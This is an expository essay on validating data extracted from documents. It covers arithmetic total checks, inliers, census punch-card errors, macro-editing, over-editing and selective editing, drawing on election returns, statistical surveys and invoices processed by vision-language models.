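Sampling more answers to find one that passes the rules doesn't help much. In one experiment, Pixtral-12B gave 16 answers per receipt, and one that satisfied the rules was kept if there was one. The share of CORD receipts with a passing record rose from 44% to 83%, but the share of passing records with every field right fell from 4.5% to 3.6%.

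A record can pass an arithmetic check even when the software skipped an equation. A company can at least avoid this by counting the equations the software evaluated and treating any record with a skipped equation as unchecked.

### How often errors cancel

Zhou and Snyder (2026), in *Table Vision*, worked out how likely it is that errors in a long column cancel. They were digitising old American election returns, in which each county has a table with one row per ward or town, one column per candidate, and a printed total at the foot. Their result limits the probability that a column passes although it contains a defect:

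probability ≤ R(R − 1)/2 × θ² × κ

R is the number of rows. θ (theta) is the probability that a given cell is defective, meaning unreadable, misread or misprinted. For each number of errors from two up, there is some probability that the errors cancel, and κ (kappa) is the highest of these probabilities.

The formula follows from the fact that a single error always makes the check fail, so a column with errors can pass only if at least two cells are wrong. There are R(R − 1)/2 pairs of cells, and both cells in a pair are wrong with probability at most θ². The errors must then add up to zero, which happens with probability at most κ. The derivation assumes that errors are independent and that the total is correct.

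Zhou and Snyder proved that κ can't exceed one half for independent errors of any kind. They estimate that it is far lower for misread digits, at 0.044, because two digit errors cancel only if they are in the same decimal place and change the total by the same amount in opposite directions. For example, a 3 in the tens place might become an 8 in one row while an 8 in the tens place becomes a 3 in another. They had no record of the model's own misreadings, so they based the estimate on 118 columns where the printed numbers didn't add up.

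The estimated defect rate θ for general elections was 0.0011, or 1.1 per thousand cells. The average county had about 47 rows, and Milwaukee had the most, with up to 693.

| | 47 rows | 693 rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of cells | 1,081 | 239,778 |
| Chance of at least one defect | 5.0% | 53% |
| Bound on passing with a defect, κ = 0.044 | 0.006% | 1.3% |
| Bound on passing with a defect, κ = 0.5 | 0.07% | 15% |

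For the average county, the chance that a column passes with a defect is about 6 in 100,000. The number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the column's length, so a column 15 times as long is over 200 times as likely to pass with a defect. Once a column has passed, the chance that it contains a defect is higher again, because so many long columns fail. This chance is the bound divided by (1 − θ)^R, the chance that a column has no defects. For 693 rows, it is 2.7%.

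Extraction errors are more common than this. If a model gets 3.4% of values wrong, as the best system in Zhang and colleagues' test did on short documents, the bound is about 0.015% for an invoice with three lines and 2.2% for one with 30 lines. That 2.2% is about 6% of the invoices that pass. Gosmar and Zenezini's near certainty is therefore about right for a subtotal, a tax and a total with independent digit errors, but much less safe for a long list of items.

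### The Wisconsin test

Zhou and Snyder tested their system on five volumes of the Wisconsin Blue Book, the state's official handbook. These cover eight elections between 1924 and 1960 in 71 counties, for a total of 2,201 columns. Vision-language models, which read images as well as text, transcribed each column twice. Where the two readings differed, a model looked again at an enlarged image of the cell. The program accepted a column only if every cell was legible, the cells added up exactly to the printed total, and either a second look at the total's cell or the totals of the party's other candidates supported the reading of the total.

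The program accepted 2,042 columns. Another 118 didn't add up, but a second reader had confirmed every cell, so the program released them with a flag marking the book's own arithmetic as wrong. It withheld the remaining 41. Longer columns failed more often, as the theory predicts. None of the 72 columns with up to 15 rows failed, but 58% of the 24 columns from Milwaukee did.

Official county results were available for 934 of the accepted columns, and 933 matched. An accepted column adds up to its printed total by definition, so comparing its sum with the official figure tests whether that total is right and whether the software cut the table at the right county line. It doesn't test the cells, because the sum would still match if two wards' votes were swapped. Zhou and Snyder likewise call the result a certificate about sums, not cells. The evidence for the cells is the bound, which depends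 on their estimates of θ and κ.

The exception was Rock County in the 1960 election for governor, where the accepted column adds up to 20,690 and the official figure is 20,890. The model may have made two or more errors that cancelled, but with κ at 0.044, the theory predicts only 0.16 such columns among the 934. Zhou and Snyder think the more likely cause is a misprint in the book, which its compilers carried into the printed total. An arithmetic check would not detect such an error in the source.

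### Wrong columns that passed

Any reordering of a column passes a check on its total, however many cells it affects. Two student typists keyed several of the old pages as a comparison, and one of them put 72 figures in the wrong place, 69 of them in another row of the same column. In one column the page had 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 2 and the typist entered 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0. Both add up to 4, so the column passed. Small places with a vote or two each are easy to misalign.

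An extracted column can pass an arithmetic check even when it is under the wrong heading. On one page of election returns, a thick double line shifted the software's column boundaries, and one candidate's total appeared under another candidate's name. The sums were still correct because the whole column had moved together. Zhou and Snyder found the error from the width of the line.

An invoice that prints its prices and amounts in both euros and Swiss francs can lead to a similar error. Each set of figures adds up, so if a model takes every figure from the wrong column, it gets every amount wrong but all six equations still hold. The limit of one half on κ doesn't apply here, because a single mistake produced all the errors.

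A check that starts from the same reading as the extraction can miss a misread value. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a system that extracts dates and deadlines from legal documents, then has a language model rewrite the rules as a program that recalculates the dates. If both versions start from the same misread date, they agree but are both wrong. Jin and colleagues found that asking the same model again also adds little, because it often repeats the same wrong value.

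A printed total is better evidence because it comes from the page. In a Minnesota table from 1889, a damaged 42 looked like a 12, and both Amazon's table reader, Textract, and one of the typists read it as 12. The check rejected both readings because the column didn't add up to the printed total, although two matching readings would normally be accepted.

The printed total is useful only if the software has found and read it. Zhou and Snyder ran the sum check on three badly scanned pages of Iowa's 1888 returns, which had 118 pixels to the inch and no row labels. They first used open-source text recognition software with many settings. The check accepted 23 columns, and all 23 were wrong. In 16 of them, the cells added up to a number that wasn't the column's printed total. Some of the matches were on small numbers, such as 2 or 7, which are easy to match by chance.

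They applied the same check to a reading of the same pages by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had 67 of the 77 columns entirely right. The check accepted 51 columns, all correct. Among the columns whose printed figures did add up on the page, it rejected all eight that contained a misreading. (Another Claude model produced the answer key, which Zhou and Snyder checked against the printed totals, so an error that left a sum intact could have escaped both.)

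The difference comes from how accurate the columns were before the check. If nearly every column is wrong, almost all the columns that pass do so by coincidence, and trying many settings makes such coincidences more likely. The bound is useless in this case too, because it divides by the chance that a column has no defects, which is close to zero. To interpret a pass, a company therefore needs to know roughly how accurate the extraction was before the check, which means comparing a sample of records with their pages.

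### Subtotals and the length of a block

When a column has subtotals to check, two errors can cancel only if they fall under the same subtotal. A column of 100 rows has 4,950 pairs of cells in which errors could cancel. A subtotal after every ten rows reduces that to 450.

Subtotals help less with figures that have slipped by a row. Zhou and Snyder suggest them as the remedy for the typist's misplaced votes, but each had moved only to the next row, and a subtotal catches such a slip only if its boundary falls between the two rows. With a boundary every ten rows, the chance of catching at least one of the three slips is at most three in ten.

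Checking both row and column totals catches more errors than checking either alone. *Unearthing the Recent Past* (Clausner, Hayes and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot project to digitise the 1961 census of England and Wales, whose detailed tables survive only as scans of old computer printouts. The team checked the extracted numbers using sums along rows, down columns and between levels of geography, such as wards and counties. If every row and column has a correct total, the smallest error that can pass both checks involves four cells at the corners of a rectangle. On an invoice, checking that quantity times price equals the line total works like checking a row total.

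Shorter blocks also waste less data, because one unreadable cell makes it impossible to check the whole column. In Milwaukee, that can mean losing 693 rows. In the 1954 race for governor, Zhou and Snyder could release William Proxmire's results for 68 of 71 counties, or 96%, but those counties accounted for only 65% of his votes.

Very short blocks have a cost too, because someone has to verify each total. To find the best length, Zhou and Snyder count verifying a total as one unit of work, and reviewing or giving up one cell as another. If a block has M rows, its total costs 1/M per cell. The block fails with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^M, and then someone has to deal with every cell in it. The expected work per cell is therefore

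1/M + 1 − (1 − θ)^M

which is lowest when M is close to 1/√θ. The economist Robert Dorfman solved the same problem in 1943 for medical tests, where a laboratory pools blood samples and tests people individually only if the pool is positive. For a θ of 0.0011, the best single block has 31 rows. Several levels of totals do better still:

| Where the totals are | Work per cell |
| --- | --- |
| Every 693 rows | 0.53 |
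| Every 47 rows | 0.072 |
| Every 31 rows | 0.066 |
| Every 10 and every 100 rows | 0.031 |
| Every 5, 30 and 180 rows | 0.023 |

At an error rate of 3.4%, the same formula gives a best block size of about six rows. An invoice with 60 lines and one subtotal is a single block ten times that size. About seven in eight such invoices would contain at least one wrong line amount, and nearly all of those would fail the check, so the company would review most of its long invoices by hand.

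Long invoices often have a running total at the foot of each page, or a subtotal for each delivery or tax rate, and a customer can check the extracted lines against these. If the schema asks only for the lines and the grand total, these checks require a few more fields. They work only if the model copies the subtotals from the page instead of calculating them from the lines it has just read.

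## Wrong values inside the normal range

Panda's program missed nearly half the errors in company accounts because no sum included the altered number. For numbers that no sum includes, a company depends on range and ratio rules, which flag unusual values but miss wrong ones that look ordinary.

In *Problems with Inliers*, Winkler defines an outlier as a value in the tail of a distribution and an inlier as a wrong value in its interior. An outlier may be correct, such as the turnover of the largest firm in an industry. Because inliers are wrong by definition, nobody can identify them just by looking at how the values are spread.

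An inlier also differs from an arithmetic error that cancels. On the sample invoice, the model misread a price as 15.70. If the company paid 15.10 on its last order, the misread price is 1.04 times the old one. That is within the bounds of 0.8 and 1.25, so the price is an inlier, although the line's equation catches it. Errors that cancel come at least in pairs, and any of them could be far outside its normal range. A single inlier can get through if no equation covers its field. On a price list, which has no line totals, 15.70 would be a silent error.

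### How a wrong value ends up in the middle

Winkler's simplest example is a Fahrenheit temperature in a column of Celsius readings. If the column covers hot-water tanks between 20 and 90 °C, a tank at 30 °C appears as 86, which would be a normal reading for another tank.

One mistake can also shift several answers together. If a firm reports its wages and hours for half the year instead of the whole year, its wages per hour don't change, so the figures pass a ratio rule, and both are normal for a smaller firm. In Winkler's version of this error, the wrong points blend in with the others when an analyst plots one answer against another, but stand out when the analyst plots them against the previous year's figures.

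Other inliers are normal for the whole file but unusual for their group. Winkler plots two variables for three sets of companies, and the relationship between the variables differs from set to set. In the combined plot, one set's errors fall among another set's correct values, but they stand out when each set is plotted separately. In his example, large companies also vary less than small ones, so bounds loose enough for the small ones can let through a wrong value from a large one.

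Sometimes an error can't be found by comparing only two fields. In the US Annual Survey of Manufactures, individual items in a sum can be poor predictors of another field even though the sum predicts it fairly well. Winkler gives an example in which three variables each explain less than a quarter of the variation in a fourth. Plotting them one at a time shows nothing unusual. The sum of twice the first, twice the second, and the third is a much better predictor, and plotting it reveals two wrong records.

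Joining records incorrectly can also introduce errors. Winkler gives the example of two business files, one listing the energy each company uses and the other the goods it makes. The files have only names and addresses in common, and these are unreliable. A wrong link gives a company another company's energy use. The energy and goods figures are both genuine, and the wrong pairs almost overwhelm the right ones.

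His remedy in nearly all these cases is to add information until the inlier becomes an outlier. For the joined files, he has to create that information. He fits a crude regression to the roughly 5% of pairs that match best on name and address, then uses it to predict the missing variable for every company. Matching the files again with this prediction as an extra field produces far fewer wrong links, even though more than a tenth of the pairs used to fit the regression were wrong.

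The added information has to be right, though. The United Nations volume includes a test by Eiwor Hoglund Davila of Statistics Sweden on a monthly survey of manufacturers' deliveries, which firms were supposed to report in thousands of kronor. Staff had corrected 38 values for January 1988. In seven of them, the firm had evidently answered in kronor, making the figure a thousand times too large. Six of the seven firms had reported December correctly, so their deliveries seemed to have jumped at least 260-fold. The seventh reported 7,403,131 for January, which the staff changed to 7,403. Its December figure was 14,648,285, almost certainly the same mistake, so its deliveries seemed only to have halved.

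Davila tested a check that scores how far each firm's change differs from the typical change, then multiplies the score by the firm's size raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0, which ignores size, the check found the six other thousandfold errors but missed this one, the largest in the file. The errors it found made up only 43% of the total correction. With a power of 0.4, it also caught the largest error, and the share rose to 99.7%. The firm's month-to-month change still looked ordinary, but at that setting a halving of deliveries counts about 46 times as much for this firm as for one with deliveries of 1,000.

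### When there is nothing to add

If a wrong value fits everything else the company knows about the record, no test can detect it. On the sample invoice, for example, the wrong date, 4 March, is as plausible as the correct one, 3 April. If the page also gave payment terms of 30 days and a due date of 3 May, the wrong date would be 60 days before the due date and the correct one 30 days before. Without the due date, the company might look at the supplier's other invoices for a date such as 17/04, which must have the day first. If there are no other invoices, the company has to ask the supplier.

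Statisticians can sometimes describe the errors as a group even when they can't identify them individually. In one of Winkler's examples, most companies report correctly, while some smaller ones leave out certain taxes and subtract stock they shouldn't. The line relating the two variables has a slope of 1.0 for the correct companies and 1.3 for all the companies together. A mixture model, which treats the file as two overlapping populations and estimates both, may recover the correct slope but may not show what any particular company's figures should have been. That may be enough for an economist studying the industry, but a company paying invoices needs each one to be right.

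The same approach does identify individual records when the populations are far apart. Istat, Italy's statistical institute, publishes software for finding values in the wrong unit. It takes logarithms, which turns multiplying by 1,000 into adding a constant. Records with the same fields in the wrong unit then form a cluster at a known distance from the correct records. Three fields give eight possible clusters, one for each combination of right and wrong units. The software estimates the probability that each record belongs to each cluster.

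A factor of 1,000 usually separates the clusters well. Recording pounds as kilograms changes a value by a factor of only 2.2, and many firms differ from one another by more than that, so the clusters overlap and assigning values to them becomes guesswork.

### The widowers of 14

In 1962 Ansley Coale and Frederick Stephan published *The Case of the Indians and the Teen-Age Widows*, about errors in the 1950 US census. The published tables showed 1,670 widowed boys aged 14, 1,475 aged 15, 1,175 aged 16 and 810 aged 17. The number didn't exceed the figure for 14-year-olds until age 22. The number of divorced boys also fell with age, from 1,320 at 14 to 575 at 17. Both numbers should rise with age, because more people have been married long enough to be widowed or divorced. The tables also contained too many American Indians aged 10 to 14 and 20 to 24.

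Coale and Stephan traced both oddities to one mistake. The Census Bureau kept each person's answers on a punch card, with a column for each digit or code. On a small share of the cards, some answers were one column too far to the right.

For a married man of 43, the code for male landed in the column for the first digit of his age, where it meant 1. The 4 from his age moved to the second digit, which made him 14, and the 3 moved into the column for marital status, where one digit meant widowed and another meant divorced. Men in their fifties became 15 and men in their sixties became 16. The number of teenage widowers fell with age because there are fewer men in each older group.

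The false Indian records came from the same slip, starting in a column further to the left. For a son or daughter of the head of the household, the code for "child" fell in the column for race, where it meant Indian. The code for male again made the person a teenager, and the code for female gave an age in the twenties. The second digit of the false age was the first digit of the real one. Few people still living with their parents are over 49, so the false ages rarely went above 14 for males or 24 for females.

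The slip was rare. The counts of widowers are all multiples of five, which fits a one-in-five sample, so the 1,670 boys probably came from 334 cards. The United States had about 9.6 million men in their forties in 1950. If one final digit in ten meant widowed, a shift on every card would have produced about 960,000 widowers of 14. The 1,670 in the tables are about 0.2% of that number. The estimate is rough because it assumes that nearly all the 14-year-old widowers were false and ignores differences between households.

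A reviewer looking at a single card would have had little reason to object, because every code was permitted and a few boys of 14 may really have been widowed. A strict rule about age and marriage, like the one Winkler calls a compromise, could have removed the false widowers along with any real ones. No rule could have done the same for the false Indians, because an Indian boy of 12 is not unusual and only the counts were odd.

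### Small errors in large groups

This kind of mistake distorts rare categories most. Suppose a census has a group of a million people, and an error in 1 of every 1,000 of their records moves the person into a category whose true size is 500. The category gains 1,000 false members, so two thirds of its 1,500 members are false. The same error rate in the other direction removes an average of only 0.5 true members.

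In general, if N records could enter the category by mistake, a share e of them do, and the category has T true members, the false share is Ne/(Ne + T). With a million records and an error rate of 1 in 1,000:

| True size of the category | False members | Share that is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |

To keep false entries below 10% of the smallest category, the error rate would have to be under about 1 in 18,000. The US census overcounted same-sex couples in the same way, when a few people in different-sex couples ticked the wrong box for sex.

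When a company searches its records for something rare, most of the results can be wrong even if the model makes few errors. Suppose it has 100,000 invoices in euros and 50 in Swiss francs, and the model swaps the two currencies on 1 in 1,000. An auditor who asks for every invoice in francs gets about 150, of which about 100 are really in euros.

The company can find these errors more efficiently by reading the 150 invoices marked as francs, since about 100 of them have the wrong currency, compared with one in every 1,000 invoices picked at random. Rare values are worth checking against the page even when the rules allow them.

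### Why repeated errors do more harm

Statistical offices tolerate many small mistakes because they mainly produce totals. Small random errors in individual records tend to cancel out in a total (de Waal, 2008, *An overview of statistical data editing*), but errors in the same direction add up.

Suppose a company adds up 10,000 invoices, each 3.00 too high or too low at random. The typical error in the total is 3.00 × √10,000, or 300. If every invoice is 3.00 too high, the total is off by 30,000, a hundred times as much. The gap widens as the number of invoices grows, because the total error from random mistakes grows with the square root of that number, while the total error from a shared mistake grows in proportion to it.

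If a company overpays one supplier by 3.00 and underpays another by the same amount, the errors cancel out in the total, but both payments are still wrong. Scattered errors therefore matter more in accounts than in official statistics.

Language models are likely to produce the shared kind of error. A clerk's mistakes vary from day to day, but a company usually runs the same model with the same instructions on every document, so if the model misreads a layout once, it will probably misread it again. The repeated $34 million in the Veterans Affairs contracts is an example. Repetition makes the damage worse but also makes the error easier to find if someone looks at many records together.

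### Starting from the totals

In macro-editing, statisticians check totals or distributions first, then trace anything strange back to the records behind it. Checking each record against rules is called micro-editing.

Checking totals can catch errors that checks on single records miss, because totals vary less in percentage terms. If a firm's working hours typically change by 10% from one month to the next, a rule strict enough to catch a 5% error in them would also flag most correct records. But if 100 such firms vary independently, their total typically changes by only 1%. The same 5% error in all 100 records would shift that total by five times its usual amount.

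In the United Nations volume, Leopold Granquist of Statistics Sweden describes a trial on a monthly survey of employment and wages at about 3,000 workplaces. His program added up the answers in 89 industry groups, compared each group with the month before, and examined individual records only in the groups that had changed suspiciously. He first ran it on a month of data that staff had already checked record by record and published, and it found two serious errors they had missed.

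Macro-editing can miss large errors too. In a later trial, the program left a few in place because they hadn't changed their group's total enough to be flagged. A very loose ratio rule on each record would have caught them easily. Granquist ran some record-level checks anyway before checking the totals, partly to deal with errors that he couldn't detect from the totals.

He also warns that neither approach can, in principle, find an error that many respondents share, such as misreading a question in the same way. Granquist's program compares each month with the last, so if firms misread a question every month, both months are wrong by the same proportion and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. In the story of the widowers, the totals did reveal a shared error, because Coale and Stephan compared them with what everyone knows about marriage and age, which didn't come from the faulty cards.

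Figures that don't change can also be a warning. Some respondents report the same figures every period, and these always fall within the bounds. Dania Ferguson's chapter in the volume describes a test for this at the US Department of Agriculture. The number of hogs a plant slaughters may hardly vary from week to week, but their total weight should change. If it doesn't, someone may have copied last week's figure.

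### The same errors in extracted records

Annual reports usually print two years side by side. If a model reads last year's column, it returns a complete set of accounts in which assets equal liabilities plus equity, because last year's accounts balanced too. The record also passes a soft rule that compares it with last year's, since nothing has changed. As in Ferguson's example, the sign of the error is an exact repeat. Hardly any firm has exactly the same total assets two years running, so a rule against exact repeats would catch the error and raise few false alarms. The rule needs last year's record, which a bank doesn't have for a new customer.

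Reports also often state amounts in thousands, with a note in small print at the top of the table. If the model misses the note, every amount in the record is a thousand times too small. The sums and ratios of these amounts still hold, and the record looks like that of a much smaller firm. Comparing the amounts with the number of employees would expose the error, because firms don't count their staff in thousands. Comparing them with last year's record would too, unless the model also missed the note last year, as probably happened with the Swedish firm in December.

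Errors from reading a neighbouring row are harder to spot from totals. Suppose a payroll lists 200 employees, and the model slips by one row, so that each person gets the next person's salary and the last person gets the first's. The file still contains the same 200 salaries, so neither the total nor the distribution reveals the error. This is Winkler's problem of wrongly linked files, and the same remedy works. If each salary is plotted against the same employee's pay last month, correct salaries lie close to a line and the slipped ones scatter widely.

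Checking dates across a batch can reveal errors that checking a single invoice can't. Suppose that during April 2026 a company receives 100 invoices dated on each day of the month, with the day written first. The model reads the month first whenever that gives a possible date. It gets the 1,800 invoices from 13 April onwards right, because no month has a number above 12. It reads the 1,200 from the first 12 days as the 4th of each month from January to December.

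A rule against future dates stops the 800 invoices that now seem to come from May or later. Of the 2,200 that pass, 300 are wrongly dated 4 January, 4 February or 4 March, including the sample invoice. An invoice dated 4 March looks normal if it arrives in April. But a count by day of the month would show that 400 of the 2,200, or 18%, are now dated the fourth, when about 3% would be normal.

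## Rules that are too strict

Narrowing the normal range can catch more wrong values, but it also flags more correct ones. The price misread as 15.70 is 4% above the price on the last order, so a rule that flags any change of more than 3% would catch it. The same rule would also flag every real 4% price increase.

Statistical offices used strict rules for decades. In the United Nations volume, Granquist reports that a very common rule in Sweden's business surveys flagged any figure that had changed by more than 10% since the previous survey. He calls the principle behind such bounds "safety first", because staff accepted a figure only if they had no reason to doubt it.

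In its quality guidelines, Statistics Canada uses the term "over-editing" for checking that has a negligible effect on the published estimates. Such checking costs money, delays publication and can damage the data, since a reviewer who has to resolve a flag may change a figure that was right. In an extreme form, which de Waal calls "creative editing", reviewers replace figures that are unlikely but correct.

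### What the checking cost

In 1997 Granquist and J. G. Kovar estimated that statistical offices spent 40% of their business survey budgets on finding and replacing faulty values. Kim and colleagues cite that estimate and a 2009 estimate of 32.6% for Statistics Sweden.

Granquist (1997) argued in *The New View on Editing* that statistical offices were spending more on checking survey data than the improvements in quality justified. The offices had believed that more and tighter checks, and more calls to respondents, meant better data. He wanted them to use the checks mainly to learn which errors people made and why, so that they could improve the survey. Similarly, a company that extracts data from invoices could notice that most failures come from one supplier's layout and change the instructions for that layout, instead of correcting the same mistake every week.

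In 1985, specialists on a monthly survey of about 2,000 Swedish manufacturers wrote a new set of checks, using everything they had learned in years of working on it. The first run produced so many error messages that they had neither the staff nor the energy to deal with them. They also knew from experience that only a small percentage of the flagged figures would contain an error that anyone could find, so they dropped the new checks at once.

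### Hit rates and miss rates

Suppose a company extracts 1,000 records, of which 20 are wrong. Its rules flag 60 records, and 15 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, the share of the reviewers' work that is useful, is 15 out of 60, or 25%. The miss rate, the share of errors that remain, is 5 out of 20, coincidentally also 25%.

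A hit rate of 25% is normal. Statistics Canada says hit rates are "often as low as 20-30%". In one month of the Swedish survey of employment and wages, the rules flagged 389 workplaces and staff found 110 errors, which is 28%. A 25% hit rate is still far better than picking records at random, which would find one error in every 50 records.

Tightening the rules lowers the miss rate and usually the hit rate too, because the bounds move into the range where most values are correct. Loosening them does the reverse. The company's results might look like this:

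| Rules | Flagged | Wrong among them | Hit rate | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looser | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Original | 60 | 15 | 25% | 25% |
| Tighter | 150 | 18 | 12% | 10% |

Moving from the looser rules to the original ones adds 40 reviews and catches five more errors, or one for every eight extra reviews. Moving from the original rules to the tighter ones adds 90 reviews and catches only three more errors, or one for every 30 extra reviews. At 45 seconds a review, the time Gosmar and Zenezini's reviewers took, finding each of those three errors takes more than 22 minutes.

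The tighter rules also send the reviewers 87 more correct records. If the reviewers wrongly change more than three of them, or about 3.4%, the company ends up with more errors than it had under the original rules. Statistics Canada warns in its guidelines that editing can reach a point where it introduces as many errors as it removes. Tired reviewers also miss errors. Very large errors sometimes got through record-by-record checking, which Granquist blames on the number of flags.

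Better extraction lowers the hit rate, through the same base-rate effect that produced the false widowers in the census. If only four of the 1,000 records were wrong, the same rules would catch about three of them and still flag about 46 correct ones, so the hit rate would fall to 6%. A company that switches to a more accurate model may therefore need looser rules.

### A few errors do most of the damage

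The miss rate counts every error equally, but some errors are much larger than others. Oliver and Thompson, in *Measuring Edit Efficiency in the Economic Directorate of the U.S. Census Bureau*, compared the figures American wholesalers reported for 2003 with the final figures after checking. The Bureau changed 238 of the 4,819 reported sales figures (4.9%), which cut the estimated total from $41.2 trillion to $2.2 trillion. Changing 7.5% of the inventory figures cut their total by 98.8%.

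Most of the reduction came from firms that had answered in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, a mistake so large that even very loose rules would catch it. But moderate errors mattered too. When Oliver and Thompson excluded every industry whose total had changed by a factor of nine or more, checking had still lowered the sales total for the rest by 27%. They found little sign of over-editing in this survey, because the Bureau's analysts made few changes of less than 10%.

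There was more wasted effort in the Swedish file of corrected deliveries from January 1988, which contained the thousandfold errors. Eight of the 38 corrections changed a figure by 18,000 kronor or less, including one from 271,455,000 kronor to 271,456,000. When it took firm size into account, Davila's check flagged 28 firms and found only nine of the errors. The 76% it missed made almost no difference to the total.

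### Scoring records by what an error would change

Selective editing turns this observation into a method. The office gives each record a score and has people review only those that score above a cut-off. The rest go through unchanged or get only automatic corrections. The most common score for a single figure, as de Waal describes it, is

w × |y − ŷ|

Here y is the reported figure and ŷ is the figure the office expected, such as last year's figure adjusted for growth. The weight w is the number of firms in the population that this firm stands for in the sample. The score is also the product of two parts:

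(|y − ŷ| / ŷ) × (w × ŷ)

The left part measures suspicion, which is the relative difference between the figure and its expected value. The right part measures influence, which is how much the firm contributes to the published total.

A company has all its invoices, not just a sample, so every weight is 1. The table compares three amounts with what the company would have expected from its last order.

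| | Expected | Invoiced | Ratio | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line 2 of the sample invoice, with the misread price | 75.50 | 78.50 | 1.04 | 3.00 |
| A machine | 50,000 | 52,000 | 1.04 | 2,000 |
| A box of screws | 10 | 30 | 3.00 | 20 |

A ratio rule with bounds of 0.8 and 1.25 flags only the screws. A score with a cut-off of 500 flags only the machine, even though its price is well inside the normal range. So selective editing can find an inlier if enough money depends on it.

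A record usually has several fields, so the office has to combine their scores. First it divides each score by something like the field's average, because scores in hours and kronor aren't comparable. Then it can add the scores up or take the highest. Taking the highest guarantees that good values in other fields can't offset a large error in one, though it may send more records to review.

Offices usually set the cut-off using an earlier survey for which they kept both the raw and the corrected files. They rank the raw records by score, replace the top 5%, for example, with the corrected versions, and calculate how much error remains. They repeat this with other percentages and choose a cut-off at which the remaining error is small compared with the sampling uncertainty. A company has no sampling uncertainty to compare the remaining error with, so it has to decide how much money it is willing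 to lose.

The Swedish specialists who dropped their checks in 1985 replaced them with a simpler version. They listed the 15 largest increases, the 15 largest decreases and the 15 largest contributions to the total, and corrected any errors they found. They stopped when further corrections no longer changed the total. More elaborate methods haven't clearly done better. Statistics Netherlands tried several statistical models that learned from past corrections which records to review. Most did worse than an ordinary score. One did slightly better, but the office didn't adopt it because it was complex and its decisions were hard to follow.

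### Loosening the rules on purpose

Several statistics offices have measured what they lose by flagging fewer records. In the Swedish survey of employment and wages, when staff checked industry totals first, the number of flagged workplaces fell from 389 to 225. Staff found 50 errors instead of 110, but the estimated number of workers didn't change in nearly nine out of ten industry groups. In a survey of Australian earnings, the statistics bureau widened the bounds of every ratio rule to three times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles. (The interquartile range is the distance between the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the values.) That would have saved 75% of the review work, and the errors left in had no significant effect on the estimates.

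The same formula would work for invoice prices. If the middle half of an item's new prices lie between 0.98 and 1.03 times the old price, the interquartile range is 0.05 and the bounds are 0.83 and 1.18.

The most detailed method comes from the Annual Business Inquiry, a yearly survey of British firms. In *A Generic Tool To Assess Impact Of Changing Edit Rules*, Silva, Bucknall and colleagues applied the old rules and a looser set to the raw 2005 file and counted the records that only the old rules flagged, which would no longer need a review. They compared those records with the corrected file to see which errors the looser rules would let through and how much the published totals would shift.

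They recommend starting with the rule that flags the most records, loosening it, recalculating, and moving down the list until further changes save little work or shift the totals too much. Very few rules cause most of the checking. Among catering firms in 2004, two rules each flagged more than 37% of the questionnaires, while two others flagged none.

A rule can also expose errors in fields it doesn't check. In an example from Silva and colleagues, a firm reports a turnover of 120 and costs of 150, made up of 140 for staff and 10 for everything else. The record fails a rule that turnover must exceed costs, and a review finds that staff costs should be 100, which makes total costs 110. If the office had loosened the rule so that costs only had to be below twice the turnover, the record would have passed with both staff costs and total costs wrong, although the rule doesn't check staff costs.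 Silva and colleagues therefore count the errors in every field of a record that staff no longer review. They also add up the sizes of the missed errors regardless of sign, because an earlier version of the tool could report no damage when two large errors cancelled.

For the 22,704 short questionnaires, which mostly come from smaller firms, they changed 16 rules across seven sectors. The number of flagged records fell 6%, from 10,211 to 9,594, and the largest shift in any estimated total was 0.65%, in catering. In that sector the looser rules missed 136 errors that the old ones had caught, and the share of flagged values that were wrong rose only from 32.2% to 33.8%.

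The Office for National Statistics, which runs the survey, had already taken a blunter step in 2005, when it exempted firms with a turnover below £250,000 from the rules. This cut the number of flagged catering questionnaires by 45.7%. Nobody had fully assessed the effect, but an internal study found that the estimates could be substantially worse if staff didn't correct the small firms' records later.

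The method assumes that the corrected file contains no errors, which Silva and colleagues admit is often untrue. It can show what loosening a rule would lose but not what tightening one would gain, because nobody checked the records that passed the old rules. A company that keeps its raw extractions and its reviewers' corrections can run the same test, but it would have to audit some of the records that passed to learn its miss rate.

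### When every record counts

Selective editing protects totals, but some people use the data for other purposes. Thompson (2001), looking for a method for the US Economic Census, required that selective editing not reduce the quality of the individual records. *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing* notes that, even for totals, the bias left by selective editing is known only through comparisons with past data, and proposes reviewing a random sample as well.

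Whether this matters for extracted documents depends on what the company does with them. If it wants to know how much it spends on office supplies, a few wrong invoices for screws won't change the answer. But in payroll, an error of 60 on one part-time employee's payslip leaves that employee 60 short, even though it is only 0.006% of a wage bill of a million and a score based on the total would never pick it out. Individual errors also mattered for the Veterans Affairs contracts, because officials were choosing which contracts to cancel and a wrong value could count against any of them.

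The score can still work if influence is defined as the cost of acting on a wrong value, instead of the record's share of a total. On the sample invoice, a change to the supplier's bank account should then score at least 292.20, the full payment.

Scoring records one at a time can also miss errors that many records share. If a model reads every invoice 3.00 too high, each one scores only 3.00, and no reasonable cut-off would flag any of them, however large the combined error. Scores on single records should therefore be used with the checks on totals and repeated values that exposed shared errors in the census and survey data.

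### Same-sex couples in three censuses

A soft rule that is too strict wastes time, while a hard one can make the data false, because the software treats a true answer as an error and replaces it.

The US census asks for each person's sex and relationship to the householder, the person who owns or rents the home. The 1990 rules did not allow a householder and spouse of the same sex. If a man reported living with his husband, the software treated the husband's sex and relationship as contradictory. O'Connell and Gooding explain in *Editing Unmarried Couples in Census Bureau Data* that it usually kept "spouse" and changed the partner's sex, so the couple was recorded as a man and a woman. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's 2001 *Technical Note on Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Data*, the software could also change the relationship, using a statistical model of neighbouring households' answers.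 It could record the partner as a sibling or, if their ages were at least 15 years apart, as a parent or child.

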